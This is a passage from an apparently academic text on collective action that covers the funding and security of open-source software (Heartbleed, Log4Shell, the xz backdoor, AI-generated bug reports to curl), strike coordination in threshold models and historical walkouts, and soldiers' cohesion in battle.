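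The gap between the two totals illustrates why best-shot goods can be worth far more than they cost to produce. The larger total calls for caution, though, because without open source, companies would buy an operating system from a supplier or share the cost of one rather than each write their own. The estimate is also sensitive to its assumptions, and the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. In *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"* (2024), Whitacre, who worked for a software company at the time, called the study behind the estimate "fundamentally flawed" and noted that the Linux Foundation had sponsored it.

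A second finding is that 5 per cent of the developers, nearly 3,000 people according to the technology news site The Decoder, created 96 per cent of the value to users. This finding doesn't depend on the exact total. Those few people also have to maintain what they wrote, so the concentration is less harmless than the formula for the volunteer's dilemma suggests, in which one author is enough.

### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor

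One person can write a feature and be done, but somebody has to maintain the program every month for as long as people use it. If the chance that someone does the necessary work in any given month is 99 per cent, the chance that it never lapses over ten years is only about 30 per cent. Security is closer to a weakest-link good, because an attacker needs only one hole, and few people enjoy looking for holes. Contributors in the 2020 survey spent just over 2 per cent of their time on security, which one called a "soul-withering chore", and had little wish to spend more.

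In April 2014 researchers revealed a bug, Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. A missing check let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords or encryption keys. The bug had been in released versions for two years and affected around half a million websites. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although some of the richest companies in the world relied on it. After the news broke, a group of these companies pledged several million dollars for OpenSSL and similar projects. They had good reason to pay earlier, but each could leave it to the others.

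Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, which Java programs use to keep records of what they do. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a certain line of text. The flaw came from a 2013 feature that the volunteer maintainers disliked but had kept so as not to break older programs. They published a first fix within days, and one fix could serve everyone, but to install it each company had to find every copy of Log4j inside its other software. Funding the maintainers might have prevented the flaw, but once the flaw existed, users would still have had to do this work themselves.

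In the third case, the attackers targeted the maintainer. Lasse Collin maintained xz, a file-compression tool, as an unpaid hobby and was struggling to keep up. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent helpful changes. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept a second maintainer. Jia Tan became that maintainer and in February 2024 hid a backdoor in a new release. The backdoor could have given the attackers control of many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it a month later after noticing that logins to a test machine took half a second too long. By then it had reached only a few versions of Linux, most of them experimental.

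A stranger who offers help can easily take over from an exhausted sole volunteer. In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, Chiang (2026) points out that the malicious code came from an account that people already trusted, as did the code in a later attack called Shai-Hulud. Closing a project to newcomers would not stop such attacks unless somebody also checked the work of insiders.

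### AI reports and the curl project

Until recently, sending a plausible contribution took some effort, which limited the number of bad ones. AI removed most of that effort, and curl was among the first projects affected. From April 2019 it paid people who reported security flaws, spending a little over $100,000 on 87 confirmed flaws. In the scheme's early years, more than 15 per cent of reports were correct. Chiang reports that the proportion fell below 5 per cent in 2025 as people used AI to invent flaws. A bounty is a selective incentive that pays for useful work, but this one now attracted people who hoped that a maintainer would accept a false report.

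Stenberg first tried milder measures. He asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts, and he shamed some publicly, which helped a little, according to the software news site LWN. At the end of January 2026 he ended the payments.

Within months the problem had changed. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had been "practically gone" since the spring and that people were now using AI to find real bugs. Better AI models probably explain more of the change than the end of the bounty, because many accurate reports arrived without payment. By May, curl was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. *The pressure* (2026) describes how checking them took up almost all of Stenberg's days. He already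 worked about 50 hours a week, and his wife began to worry about his hours for the first time. He could not ignore the reports because some described real flaws.

More bug reports make curl safer, but the people who find the bugs are not the ones who have to deal with them. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities from a free scanning service that the project had asked to join. As Stenberg explained in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and following the advice in the last report would have created the flaw it described. So 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing. But some fixes took considerable human work, eleven bugs were still waiting when he wrote, and nobody had yet looked at 23 further bugs in the same delivery. Users had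 run into few of these problems. He suggested that curl might leave the scheme if the findings stayed so trivial.

### How widespread the pressure is

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, looked for similar pressure in 294 popular projects. They used data from 2023 and 2024 to predict activity in 2025 without a surge in AI use. Pull requests were 6.8 per cent above the prediction. The share that maintainers accepted fell by about 1 per cent overall, but by 18 per cent for people who contributed to a project just once.

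The increase is about 520 pull requests a week across all 294 projects, or fewer than two per project, and one-time contributors sent only 25 of them. These averages don't support the title's comparison to a cyberattack that overwhelms a website with traffic. The study also had no comparison group without AI, so its method counts any unexpected change in 2025 as an effect of AI. The fall in acceptance is more worrying than the increase, since many maintainers start out as one-time contributors.

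The volume has grown since then. In June 2026, AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, who estimated that about a quarter of the pull requests they received were low-quality or AI-generated. That category combines good AI-written code with bad code of any origin. Large projects reported the most, and their maintainers' greatest worry about AI was burnout.

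AI can also help maintainers check contributions, and three-quarters of those in the survey used it for this. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) examines projects that adopted an automatic reviewer on GitHub in 2025. Maintainers dealt with human contributions faster, but the number of pull requests jumped. Over time people sent fewer while bots kept sending more, and the bots' contributions took longer to review, so maintainers still ended up with more work.

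Projects have responded mainly by restricting who may contribute. In 2026 GitHub let maintainers turn off pull requests, accept them only from approved collaborators, or limit how many an outsider can have open. Chiang reports that 24 of the 221 prominent projects whose policies one website tracks ban AI-generated contributions, and that most of the others accept them on conditions such as disclosure. The Ladybird web browser takes code only from its maintainers.

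Such limits save time now but may leave fewer people to take over later. A less drastic option is to screen changes automatically, as curl does. Every pull request has to pass about 200 checks before a maintainer looks at it, so bad changes take up little of the maintainers' time and newcomers with good ones can still contribute. In the survey by Afroz and colleagues, 73 per cent of practitioners said they were likely to tighten checks of this kind. Only 34 per cent were likely to recruit more people to sort submissions, perhaps because recruiting takes time they lack.

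### Whether AI will remove the reasons to contribute

AI may also weaken the rewards that led people to contribute. A developer who asks an AI agent to build something may not know which open-source packages it used, and so never reads their documentation, reports a bug or hires their authors. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) modelled the consequences in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*. In their model, AI makes new software easier to build, which encourages people to write more of it. But authors earn rewards only from people who use their packages directly, so they lose income as more use goes through AI.

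The second effect is much stronger. If 70 per cent of use goes through AI, then with the study's preferred figures the cost of building software falls by about 12 per cent, while developers' reward per user falls by 70 per cent. The number of shared packages also falls by 70 per cent, and the formulas imply that users are roughly 36 per cent worse off, even though AI makes each remaining package easier to use. To keep as many people developing software as before, the reward per user could fall by no more than 11 per cent.

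Some evidence supports the first step. Downloads of Tailwind, a tool for designing web pages, have kept rising, but its creator said in January 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 per cent. Activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites where few people had access to ChatGPT.

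The model fits Tailwind unusually well because Tailwind depended on visitors who might buy its paid products. Linux doesn't rely on visitors in this way, since a chip maker will pay engineers to improve it even if nobody reads its documentation. People who write programs for their own use don't need visitors either. Koren and colleagues calculate that open source could keep its current number of developers if 84 per cent of their rewards came from sources that don't depend on how people use the software. They think current funding falls well short of that, but some projects could be much closer than others because their developers are employed to work on them or use the software themselves. The model also assumes that human labour remains essential, so it may underestimate how far AI will reduce the cost of writing and maintaining code. The paper's title is too sweeping, but small projects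 that depend on their users' attention do seem to be in danger.

### Who pays for maintenance

Organisations put an estimated $7.7 billion a year into open source, mostly as their employees' working time, which they direct towards what they need. ITPro's *The open source industry is booming as firms invest billions* reports that over half of the money they give directly goes to contractors and only 4 per cent to maintainers. A company that relies on hundreds of packages may not know who maintains most of them, and if it pays for one, its competitors benefit equally.

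Large sums tend to come after a disaster, as they did for OpenSSL. Stenberg wrote that he was jealous of projects whose terrible bugs had brought them money and staff. Curl has had no such bug, and support contracts with some of the companies that use it fund full-time work. These contracts don't rely on generosity, because customers get something that free riders don't.

Some newer schemes try to fund projects before anything goes wrong. Germany's government created the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022 to support software that the economy depends on, using taxes to avoid the free-rider problem within Germany. In late 2024 GitHub and its partners announced a $1.25 million fund that gives projects $10,000 each to improve their security, which is useful to a volunteer but would not pay a programmer's salary for long.

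Help can also take the form of labour. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports before sending them privately to six projects. The companies running the AI thus did much of the checking that would otherwise have fallen to the maintainers.

Koren and colleagues propose a more general solution, in which AI companies would pay the maintainers of each package according to how often the companies' agents use it, much as music services pay artists. The companies could easily record that use. But a company that refused to pay could still use the same packages and would have lower costs than its rivals, so the scheme would itself need an agreement among competitors.

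## Strikes: how workers walk out together and stay out

A strike needs many workers, whereas one programmer can write a software feature for everybody. Workers have to decide whether to strike before they know how many others will join them. If they win, the raise usually goes to everyone in the same job, including people who kept working, and it can spread further. MacDonald (2026), in *After eight-week strike, some Nova Scotia long-term care workers ratify contract*, reported on a strike by 3,600 Canadian care workers, most of whom had stayed out for eight weeks. The deal that staff at one Halifax nursing home approved set the economic pattern for the whole sector.

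Suppose 1,000 workers could each win a raise worth $8,000 over the life of a contract by striking for five weeks and losing $5,000 each in wages. If they all strike and win, each is $3,000 better off. But one extra striker might raise the chance of winning by only a tenth of a percentage point, in which case that worker gives up $5,000 for an expected gain of $8.

Starting a strike is largely an assurance problem. An employer can replace ten people who walk out far more easily than 900, so even a worker who would never free ride has good reason to wait until enough others have committed. Once the strike is under way, the problem is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because workers can free ride on those who stay out, and the temptation grows as savings run out.

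### How one person can stop a walkout

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) assigned each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. The main example was a riot, but Granovetter also listed strikes among the applications and expected teachers without secure jobs to have higher thresholds than tenured teachers.

If 100 workers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, all of them eventually walk out. The worker with threshold 0 leaves regardless. The worker with threshold 1 sees one person outside and follows, which brings out the worker with threshold 2, and so on. But if the worker with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first worker would still walk out and nobody would follow.

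| Thresholds of the 100 workers | Average threshold | Number who walk out |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 49.51 | 1 |
| 1 for everybody | 1 | 0 |

In general, if r(t) is the share of workers who are out at time t, and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are r or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The walkout stops growing when F(r) = r. In the second workplace, it stops at one worker because only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower.

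A visitor would probably call the first workforce militant and the second contented, apart from one hothead, although 99 of the 100 workers are the same in both. In the last row, everyone is eager to strike, but they all stay at their desks waiting for somebody else to begin. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) make the same point, that an eager group can fail to mobilise while a much less eager one mobilises completely. A quiet workplace is therefore weak evidence that its workers are satisfied.

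### What a ballot changes

In Granovetter's threshold model, workers decide whether to strike based only on how many others have already walked out. A strike ballot lets them find out how many others are willing to strike before anyone takes a risk.

Suppose the second workplace, where the cascade stopped at one worker, holds a strike ballot, and each worker votes yes if they would be willing to walk out with 50 others. Fifty-one workers have thresholds of 50 or lower, so the ballot passes by 51 to 49. Each of the 51 can now expect 50 companions, and they all leave together. The worker with threshold 51 follows, then the worker with threshold 52, until all 100 are out, although no one's threshold has changed. In the third workplace, the vote would be unanimous.

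This resembles Battaglini and Palfrey's volunteer scheme, in which the organiser first counts the people willing to take part and calls off the effort if there are too few. A real ballot is less reliable than in the example, because a secret yes vote doesn't commit anyone to strike, and some who vote yes may still go to work. Unions therefore usually want a large majority and a high turnout before they call a strike.

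A ballot also lets everyone walk out at the same moment, which makes punishment harder. *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2025) models activists who get the chance to act one at a time, against an opponent, such as a government, that can punish only a few of them. Suppose an employer can sack only one person. It does better to hold back when the first worker strikes, because sacking that worker would leave it with no threat and everybody else could safely walk out. While it holds back, a second striker faces a one-in-two chance of being sacked. If that is frightening enough, the second worker stays at work and the strike never grows. An employer that reacts quickly can therefore deter a large workforce even if it can punish very few people, provided the strike needs many people to be worthwhile.

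If 50 workers walk out together, the risk to each falls to one in 50. To deter them, the employer would have to be able to punish many people, which takes far more resources than reacting quickly to the first few.

### Chicago in 1886

Workers can also coordinate on a date without a ballot. In October 1884 about two dozen delegates from American unions resolved that the working day should last eight hours from 1 May 1886. Their federation had no money or authority, and even sympathetic activists expected only a few strong unions to succeed. When the day came, more than 200,000 workers across the country struck for shorter hours.

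Biggs (2003), in *Positive feedback in collective mobilization*, studied how this happened in Chicago. On 1 May and the following Monday, 66,000 people there went on strike, and perhaps another 37,000 won concessions without striking. Together they made up close to half of the city's wage workers. Only about 40,000 workers belonged to a labour organisation at the time, so many strikers had no union. Some groups formed one after walking out.

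Biggs gives three reasons why joining a strike becomes more attractive as it grows: the strike is more likely to win, the employer is less able to single anyone out, and those who keep working face more moral pressure and more retaliation from their colleagues. All three applied when the freight handlers of one railway struck. They marched from depot to depot, and within a few hours their number rose from 400 to 1,500. At some depots the men cheered and left immediately. At one depot the men locked themselves in, and the crowd came back with reinforcements, pulled down the doors and persuaded them to join.

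These reasons explain how a strike spreads among people who will win or lose together. But mobilisation also spread from one trade to another, even though a victory for carpenters did little for freight handlers. Biggs argues that each group took the confidence of others as a sign that it could win too. Well-paid craftsmen had mostly organised before 1886. Among the lowest-paid workers, whom employers could replace most easily, half of the organisations formed in the last three months of the upsurge, March to May 1886. We would expect this order if the most vulnerable workers had the highest thresholds.

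Biggs also tested more conventional explanations. A statistical model based on unemployment, earnings, prices and politics predicts slightly fewer strikers than average for 1886. That is consistent with contagion but doesn't prove it, since yearly national figures can miss a great deal. The order in which workers organised is better evidence, though organisers may simply have found craftsmen easier to reach.

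The optimism had little basis in victories. Three major Chicago strikes had ended in defeat that March and April, yet demands kept growing. Workers at one furniture maker asked for changes that would have raised their hourly pay by half. The cascade had brought people out on strike without weakening their employers, who soon counterattacked. By the end of the year the Knights of Labor, briefly the largest labour organisation in the world, was divided and discredited.

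American strikes still come in bursts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *30 major work stoppages began in 2025 and idled 306,800 workers* (2026) lists 25,300 workers in major stoppages in 2017, 485,200 in 2018, 27,000 in 2020 and 458,900 in 2023. Contagion can't explain all of this, because many contracts happen to expire together, and the Bureau counts only stoppages of at least 1,000 workers, so a few big disputes can change a year's total sharply. But the jump in 2018 came largely from teachers, who copied one another's strikes.

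### West Virginia in 2018

Teachers in West Virginia had no legal right to strike or bargain collectively. Their pay was among the lowest in the country, their health insurance was becoming more expensive, and the legislature was offering a 2 per cent raise. On 2 February 2018 teachers in a few southern counties walked out for a day. The unions then organised votes in schools across the state and let non-members take part. On 22 February about 20,000 teachers went on strike, along with thousands of bus drivers, cooks and other staff, and schools closed in all 55 counties.

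The state's attorney general called the strike unlawful, but the state could hardly dismiss all the strikers when it already had hundreds of teaching posts it couldn't fill. County school officials also made the strike much easier by closing the schools, so no teacher had to decide each morning whether to cross a picket line, and most lost little or no pay.

On 27 February the governor and the union leaders announced a deal for a 5 per cent raise and told teachers to go back to work. The teachers refused, because the legislature had not yet passed the raise and the money for health insurance was still uncertain. The strike went on for another week without the leaders' approval, until a law gave all state employees 5 per cent. Teachers in Oklahoma, Kentucky and Arizona, who staged walkouts that spring, had a successful strike to copy, which the Chicago workers of 1886 did not.

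The unions helped start the strike but could not stop it. This makes it hard to know how much leaders matter, since they may tend to appear where workers are already willing to act.

### What union leaders add

Two experiments in Myanmar tried to separate the influence of leaders from the mood of their followers. For *Leaders in Social Movements* (2025), Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues worked with the country's largest union confederation before talks on the national minimum wage. They studied 916 workers from 17 garment factories and 170 "line leaders", who recruit members and pass on complaints. These leaders are not paid for the role, and 41 per cent said their union activity had caused them trouble at work.

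In the first experiment, groups of five or six people discussed the minimum wage for half an hour. The researchers randomly placed a line leader in some groups without telling anyone. In those groups, workers' preferred wage ended up 22 per cent closer to the level the union wanted. It didn't move significantly closer to what the typical worker in the group had wanted at the start, so leaders seem to have persuaded people to accept the union's position more than they helped them find a compromise. Leaders from another factory, whom few workers knew, had a similar effect.

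The second experiment tested whether leaders could get people to act. Organising a real strike would have put workers in danger, so the researchers invited them to give up the rest of their Sunday, their only day off, to answer a survey that would help the union in the wage talks. For each group whose members all stayed, the researchers would give about $5.60 to the union's training centre. Some workers heard that a leader was inviting only one member of their group, and others that a leader was inviting all but one.

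Workers who heard that a leader was inviting nearly everyone were 12 percentage points more likely to stay, a 36 per cent increase over the comparison group. A personal invitation from a leader made no difference by itself. An assurance problem would produce this pattern, because workers responded to the news about other people. But Boudreau and colleagues call the result suggestive. The pandemic cut the experiment short, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

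The design also gives a reason for doubt, because only about a third of the comparison group stayed. If five people each have a one in three chance of staying, independently, all five will stay about once in 243 tries. Workers who understood this had little reason to stay for the sake of the group donation. They may have read a leader's many invitations as a sign that the survey was important, which is useful to an organiser but is not the same as solving a coordination problem. Giving up an afternoon is also a much smaller sacrifice than risking a job.

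### Strike pay

Workers need money while they are on strike. Strike pay is a selective incentive because a union gives it only to those who stay out, and often only to those who turn up for picket duty. Members build up the fund through their dues in ordinary years, before a strike stops their wages.

The weakness of a strike fund is that the employer can calculate when it will run out. In September 2023 the United Auto Workers had about $825 million in its fund and paid strikers $500 a week. If all of its roughly 146,000 members at Ford, General Motors and Stellantis had struck, payments of $73 million a week would have emptied the fund in about 11 weeks. The union instead called out about 13,000 workers at three plants. Strike pay for them came to $6.5 million a week, which the fund could have covered for more than two years. The union added more plants when talks stalled, and the companies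 settled after about six weeks, agreeing to raise pay by 25 per cent over the contract.

This tactic put most of the cost on a minority. Tens of thousands of members kept drawing full wages and received the same raise as the strikers, which would normally look like free riding. Members accepted this because the union chose who went out, and any of them might be called out next.

### Pickets and strike-breakers

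A picket line can turn back deliveries and customers, and it also makes strike-breaking visible. A worker who might otherwise return quietly has to walk past colleagues, who will call them a scab and remember it.

In *Coordination Without Organization*, Breza, Kaur and Krishnaswamy (2019) measured how much farm labourers' willingness to accept a wage cut depends on whether their neighbours can hear the offer. Their experiment covered 183 villages in the Indian state of Odisha, where unions hardly exist. In each village, a local farmer offered real jobs to randomly chosen workers, 502 in all, during the season when work is scarce. Some farmers offered the usual daily wage and others offered 10 per cent less. Some made the offer inside the worker's home and others in the street, where neighbours could hear.

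An estimated 26 per cent of agricultural workers accepted the lower wage when the offer was private, but only 1.8 per cent did when it was public. At the usual wage, workers were about as likely to accept in public as in private, with no detectable difference, so the gap was not just shyness about taking jobs in the street. Workers lost work by refusing, as those who received the low offer in public were 59 per cent less likely to be employed over the following week than those who received it in private.

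They had reason to worry about how their neighbours would react. Nine in ten workers said others would be angry with someone who accepted a wage cut. Such a person might hear about fewer jobs or be left out of evening drinking. In a separate game, 37 per cent of players paid some of their own money to punish an anonymous worker who had taken the lower wage, even when that worker lived in a distant village and could not affect the players' own pay. Nobody paid to punish workers who had accepted the usual wage.

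These labourers kept wages up without a leader, a ballot or a strike fund. But they had to refuse only a day or two of work at a time, and they lived among the people who would judge them. In a large city, by contrast, many strikers could take another job for a few weeks without anyone finding out.

Unions have tried to make the penalty more formal. An American union can fine members who cross its picket line. But in 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that members may resign during a strike, when the other strikers most need them to stay, and cannot be fined for working after they resign.

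### Who pays for the union between strikes

Ballots, organisers and strike funds cost money, and workers can benefit from them without joining the union. An American union that represents a workplace must bargain for everyone in it. Until 2018, 22 states allowed public-sector unions to charge non-members a fee for this. Mark Janus, who worked for the state of Illinois, objected to paying about $45 a month, 78 per cent of full dues. In *Janus v. AFSCME*, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that compulsory fees violated public employees' freedom of speech.

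Nearly all the fee-payers stopped paying. The American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME), the union in the case, had about 112,000 of them in 2017 and about 2,000 in 2018. At the Service Employees International Union, the number fell from about 104,000 to about 6,000. These drops are weaker evidence than they seem, because the fee-payers had never chosen to join and the ruling ended their payments automatically.

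The members are a better test. Before the ruling, a union member in Illinois with a job like Janus's would have saved only about a fifth of the dues by leaving. Afterwards, members who left saved all of their dues, and the union still had to represent them. On Olson's argument, members should have left in large numbers. But the share of American public employees who belonged to a union fell only from 34.4 per cent in 2017 to 32.2 per cent in 2024, and it had already been falling slowly before the ruling.

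Loyalty and inertia probably each explain part of this. Unions had spent months before the ruling asking members to recommit, and some agreements let people stop their dues only during a few weeks each year. Teachers' unions also offer legal help and liability insurance only to members. The response to the ruling therefore shows that most members will keep paying when they no longer have to, at least while staying is easier than leaving.

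Members were much less loyal in Wisconsin, where a 2011 law took away most of what public-sector unions could offer. It limited bargaining to basic wages, stopped employers from collecting dues and made unions win a vote every year to stay certified. Union membership fell from 14.2 per cent of all workers in the state in 2010 to 8.3 per cent in 2015. Because these changes came together, nobody can say how much of the fall came from free riding and how much from workers who saw little left to pay for.

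Some European unions can offer workers a stronger reason to join. In Sweden, Denmark and Finland, unions set up the state-subsidised funds that pay unemployment benefit. This is called the Ghent system, after the Belgian city where it began. Workers can generally join a fund without joining the union, but many treat the two memberships as one. Around two-thirds of employees in these countries belonged to unions in the late 2010s, compared with about half in Norway, which gave up the system in 1938.

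Changes within countries are better evidence than that comparison. In 2007 the Swedish government sharply raised the fees for the funds, and union membership dropped from 77 per cent of employees in 2006 to 71 per cent in 2008. Membership did not recover when the fees came back down in 2014. In Finland, an independent fund began to offer the same insurance without union membership in the early 1990s. The economists Petri Böckerman and Roope Uusitalo found that the fund was the main reason membership then fell by more than ten percentage points in under ten years.

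A benefit that workers receive, or believe they receive, only as members can therefore sustain a very large organisation. Even so, most Swedish workers stayed after the fees rose, as most American public employees did after *Janus*.

### A strike that held and a strike that broke

The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 lasted 148 days. About 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America stopped writing for film and television studios, mainly over pay from streaming, the size of writing teams and the use of AI. Before the strike, 98 per cent of those who voted had authorised it, on a turnout of 79 per cent, so members knew that most of their colleagues were willing to walk out.

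The guild offered loans and grants but no regular strike pay, and many writers ran short of money. Writers could have worked secretly at home, out of sight of the pickets. But the guild could discipline members who did so, and it could permanently bar non-members from joining if they wrote for the studios during the strike. Since most good writing jobs go through the guild, strike-breaking could have ended a young writer's career. Pickets also shut down many productions because lorry drivers and crew members would not cross them. In July the actors also went on strike, which stopped most of the filming that had continued from finished scripts.

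The guild valued the final agreement at $233 million a year, compared with $86 million for the studios' offer before the strike. The agreement also limited the use of AI, and 99 per cent of those voting approved it.

The British miners stayed out for far longer, from March 1984 to March 1985, and lost. The state-owned National Coal Board planned to close about 20 pits that year, which would cut 20,000 jobs. Miners in Yorkshire and Scotland walked out, and the National Union of Mineworkers supported them and sent pickets to other coalfields. But its leaders, headed by Arthur Scargill, never held a national ballot. Their supporters argued that miners in pits safe from closure should have no right to vote other men out of their jobs.

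In Nottinghamshire, where most pits seemed secure, 73 per cent voted against a strike in a local ballot, and the majority kept working. At the peak, about three-quarters of the country's miners were on strike. The rest went on producing coal, which helped keep power stations running. Many of those who worked said they would have joined a strike approved by a national vote. Some would presumably have worked anyway, but the lack of a national ballot gave them a respectable reason to do so.

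It also left the union open to legal challenge. Judges ruled that the union could not call the strike official without a ballot, and in October 1984 they ordered the seizure of its assets after it refused to pay a fine. The union paid no regular strike money, but the government reduced benefits for strikers' families as if it did.

In November the Coal Board offered Christmas bonuses to men who returned. Each man who went back made victory less likely and made it less shameful for others to follow. This was Granovetter's cascade in reverse, and Biggs notes that positive feedback can drive a decline as well as a rise. By the end of February the Board claimed that more than half of the miners were at work. On 3 March union delegates voted by 98 to 91 to go back without an agreement.

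The miners were weaker mainly because a large group of them never joined the strike and could supply the coal that the strikers were withholding. A ballot would have been the union's best chance to bring that group in, or to find out beforehand that it would not join. Strike pay doesn't explain the difference between the two strikes, since neither union paid it. Social pressure doesn't either, since it was probably stronger in mining villages than in Los Angeles. In South Wales, more than nine in ten miners were still out after a year.

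Even a united union might have lost, because the government had spent years building up coal stocks and could burn more oil and send thousands of police to keep working pits open. The union had won national strikes in 1972 and 1974 after national ballots, but the government was far less prepared then. The studios had also stockpiled scripts, but not enough to keep the industry going once the actors left.

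### Strikes without the law's help

Several of these cases suggest that strikes don't depend mainly on compulsion, although Olson thought that large unions owed their strength mainly to compulsion, such as the closed shop. The Chicago workers of 1886 had no legal right to bargain and often no union. The labourers in Odisha had no organisation, and the West Virginia teachers broke the law.

A more recent example is the strike by about 10,000 Air Canada flight attendants in August 2025. One of their main complaints was that the airline paid them little or nothing for work before take-off and after landing. More than 99 per cent of those who voted had supported a strike. Within about 12 hours, the Canadian government used Section 107 of the labour code to send the dispute to arbitration. The labour board ordered the attendants back to work and then declared the strike unlawful, but they stayed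 out. The union and the airline reached a deal after three days. The Canadian Press' *A quick look at recent airline labour disputes* (2026) lists the strike among those that briefly halted the country's biggest airlines.

*Unpaid Work Won't Fly* (2026), published in the union-friendly *Perspectives Journal*, credits the strikers' defiance with forcing the company to resume negotiations. That seems right, given how quickly the talks resumed. The victory was partial, though. Pay for ground work started at half the normal rate, and when members later rejected the wage offer by 99 per cent, the deal had already ruled out another strike over it.

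An earlier strike in the same industry ended differently. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air-traffic controllers walked out illegally. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed more than 11,000. The controllers had acted together, as the Canadian attendants later did, and their skills were also hard to replace. But the government, unlike most employers, was able to dismiss nearly all the strikers at once. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work could keep a reduced service running, and the government was willing to accept years of disruption while it trained new staff.

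Successful illegal strikes attract more attention than walkouts that collapse on the first morning, so a list of famous cases makes striking illegally look safer than it is. The cases do show that workers can start a strike, and win a short one, without legal support. Keeping an organisation going afterwards seems to depend more on the law. The Knights of Labor in Chicago grew tenfold in the year to July 1886 without any legal right to bargain, but the national organisation was falling apart by December. The Nordic unions have kept most of their members for decades, and they have had a state-subsidised benefit to offer them.

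## Military cohesion: comrades, beliefs and punishment

Soldiers, like strikers, are tempted to leave the effort to others, but they risk their lives rather than a few weeks' wages, and the army can punish them for leaving. *An economic theory of military tactics* (Brennan and Tullock, 1982) treats an army as a collection of individuals whose interests conflict with those of their comrades and commanders as well as the enemy. A soldier who runs barely affects the battle and may save his own life, but if all the soldiers run, more of them die than if they had all stood.

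Suppose 100 spearmen face a cavalry charge. With all of them in place, the line has a 90 per cent chance of holding, and one missing man lowers the chance to 89 per cent. If the line holds, 10 per cent of the men in it die, while a man who ran has a 2 per cent chance of dying. If it breaks, the horsemen kill 80 per cent of those still standing and 40 per cent of those who ran.

| One soldier's risk of death | Everyone else stands | Everyone else runs |
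|---|---|---|
| If he stands | 17% | 80% |
| If he runs | 6% | 40% |

The men face a prisoner's dilemma, because running is safer for each man whatever the others do, but each man's risk is 17 per cent if they all stand and 40 per cent if they all run.

If the line were closer to a weakest-link good, one gap would matter far more, because the enemy could get through it and attack everyone else from behind. Suppose one man's departure cut the chance of holding from 90 to 50 per cent. Running would then carry a 21 per cent risk of death, higher than the risk from standing, and the dilemma would become an assurance problem, in which each man would rather stand if he expected the others to. How closely a real line fits this description depends on its depth and whether reserves can fill a gap. One man's departure hardly matters among thousands of riflemen but may matter in a four-man machine-gun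 crew, so organising men into small units can change the problem even before they become friends.

These calculations count only survival. Econlib's *Soldiers as Price Takers* (2019) uses similar reasoning to conclude that most soldiers would do best simply to stay alive, but a combat veteran objected in the comments that soldiers don't go to war to stay alive. Those who hold their ground must care about something else or fear something worse. Researchers have mostly looked for the explanation in soldiers' comrades, their beliefs and their own army's punishments.

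### Loyalty to a small group

In 1948 the sociologists Shils and Janowitz tried to explain why German soldiers had fought so hard in a war they were losing. They attributed this largely to a soldier's relationships within his company, which they called his primary group. He kept fighting as long as the group held together and met his needs for affection and respect. Fritz (1996), in *We are Trying... to Change the Face of the World*, quotes their view that Nazi convictions sustained the army's "extraordinary tenacity" only "to a very slight extent". Shils and Janowitz made exceptions for a hard core of committed Nazis and for a widespread trust in Hitler that lasted until late in the war.

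Much of their evidence came from prisoners of war, who had stopped fighting and had good reason to tell Allied interrogators that they had cared about their friends and not about Hitler.

In *Cowards and Heroes*, Costa and Kahn (2001) studied soldiers' behaviour in the American Civil War by following 31,854 white enlisted men in 303 Union Army infantry companies. About 10 per cent of the men deserted. A company had roughly 100 men, usually from the same area, who wrote home about who had behaved well and who had not.

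Costa and Kahn had no direct measure of friendship, so they measured how similar the men in each company were. For occupations and birthplaces they used a fragmentation index,

fragmentation = 1 − the sum of the squared shares of each group.

This is roughly the chance that two men picked at random belong to different groups. A company made up only of farmers scores 0, and one with 80 per cent farmers and 20 per cent labourers scores 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. The average for occupation was 0.55. They also measured how much ages varied. They then used their model to predict how many men would have deserted under different conditions.

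| Condition | Predicted desertion |
|---|---|
| Companies as they were | 9.4% |
| Everyone in a company has the same occupation | 4.7% |
| Everyone in a company is the same age | 4.2% |
| Same occupation, age and birthplace | 1.6% |
| No deaths in the company, and the Union wins every major battle | 6.0% |
| All volunteers who joined in 1861 from strongly pro-Lincoln counties | 5.4% |

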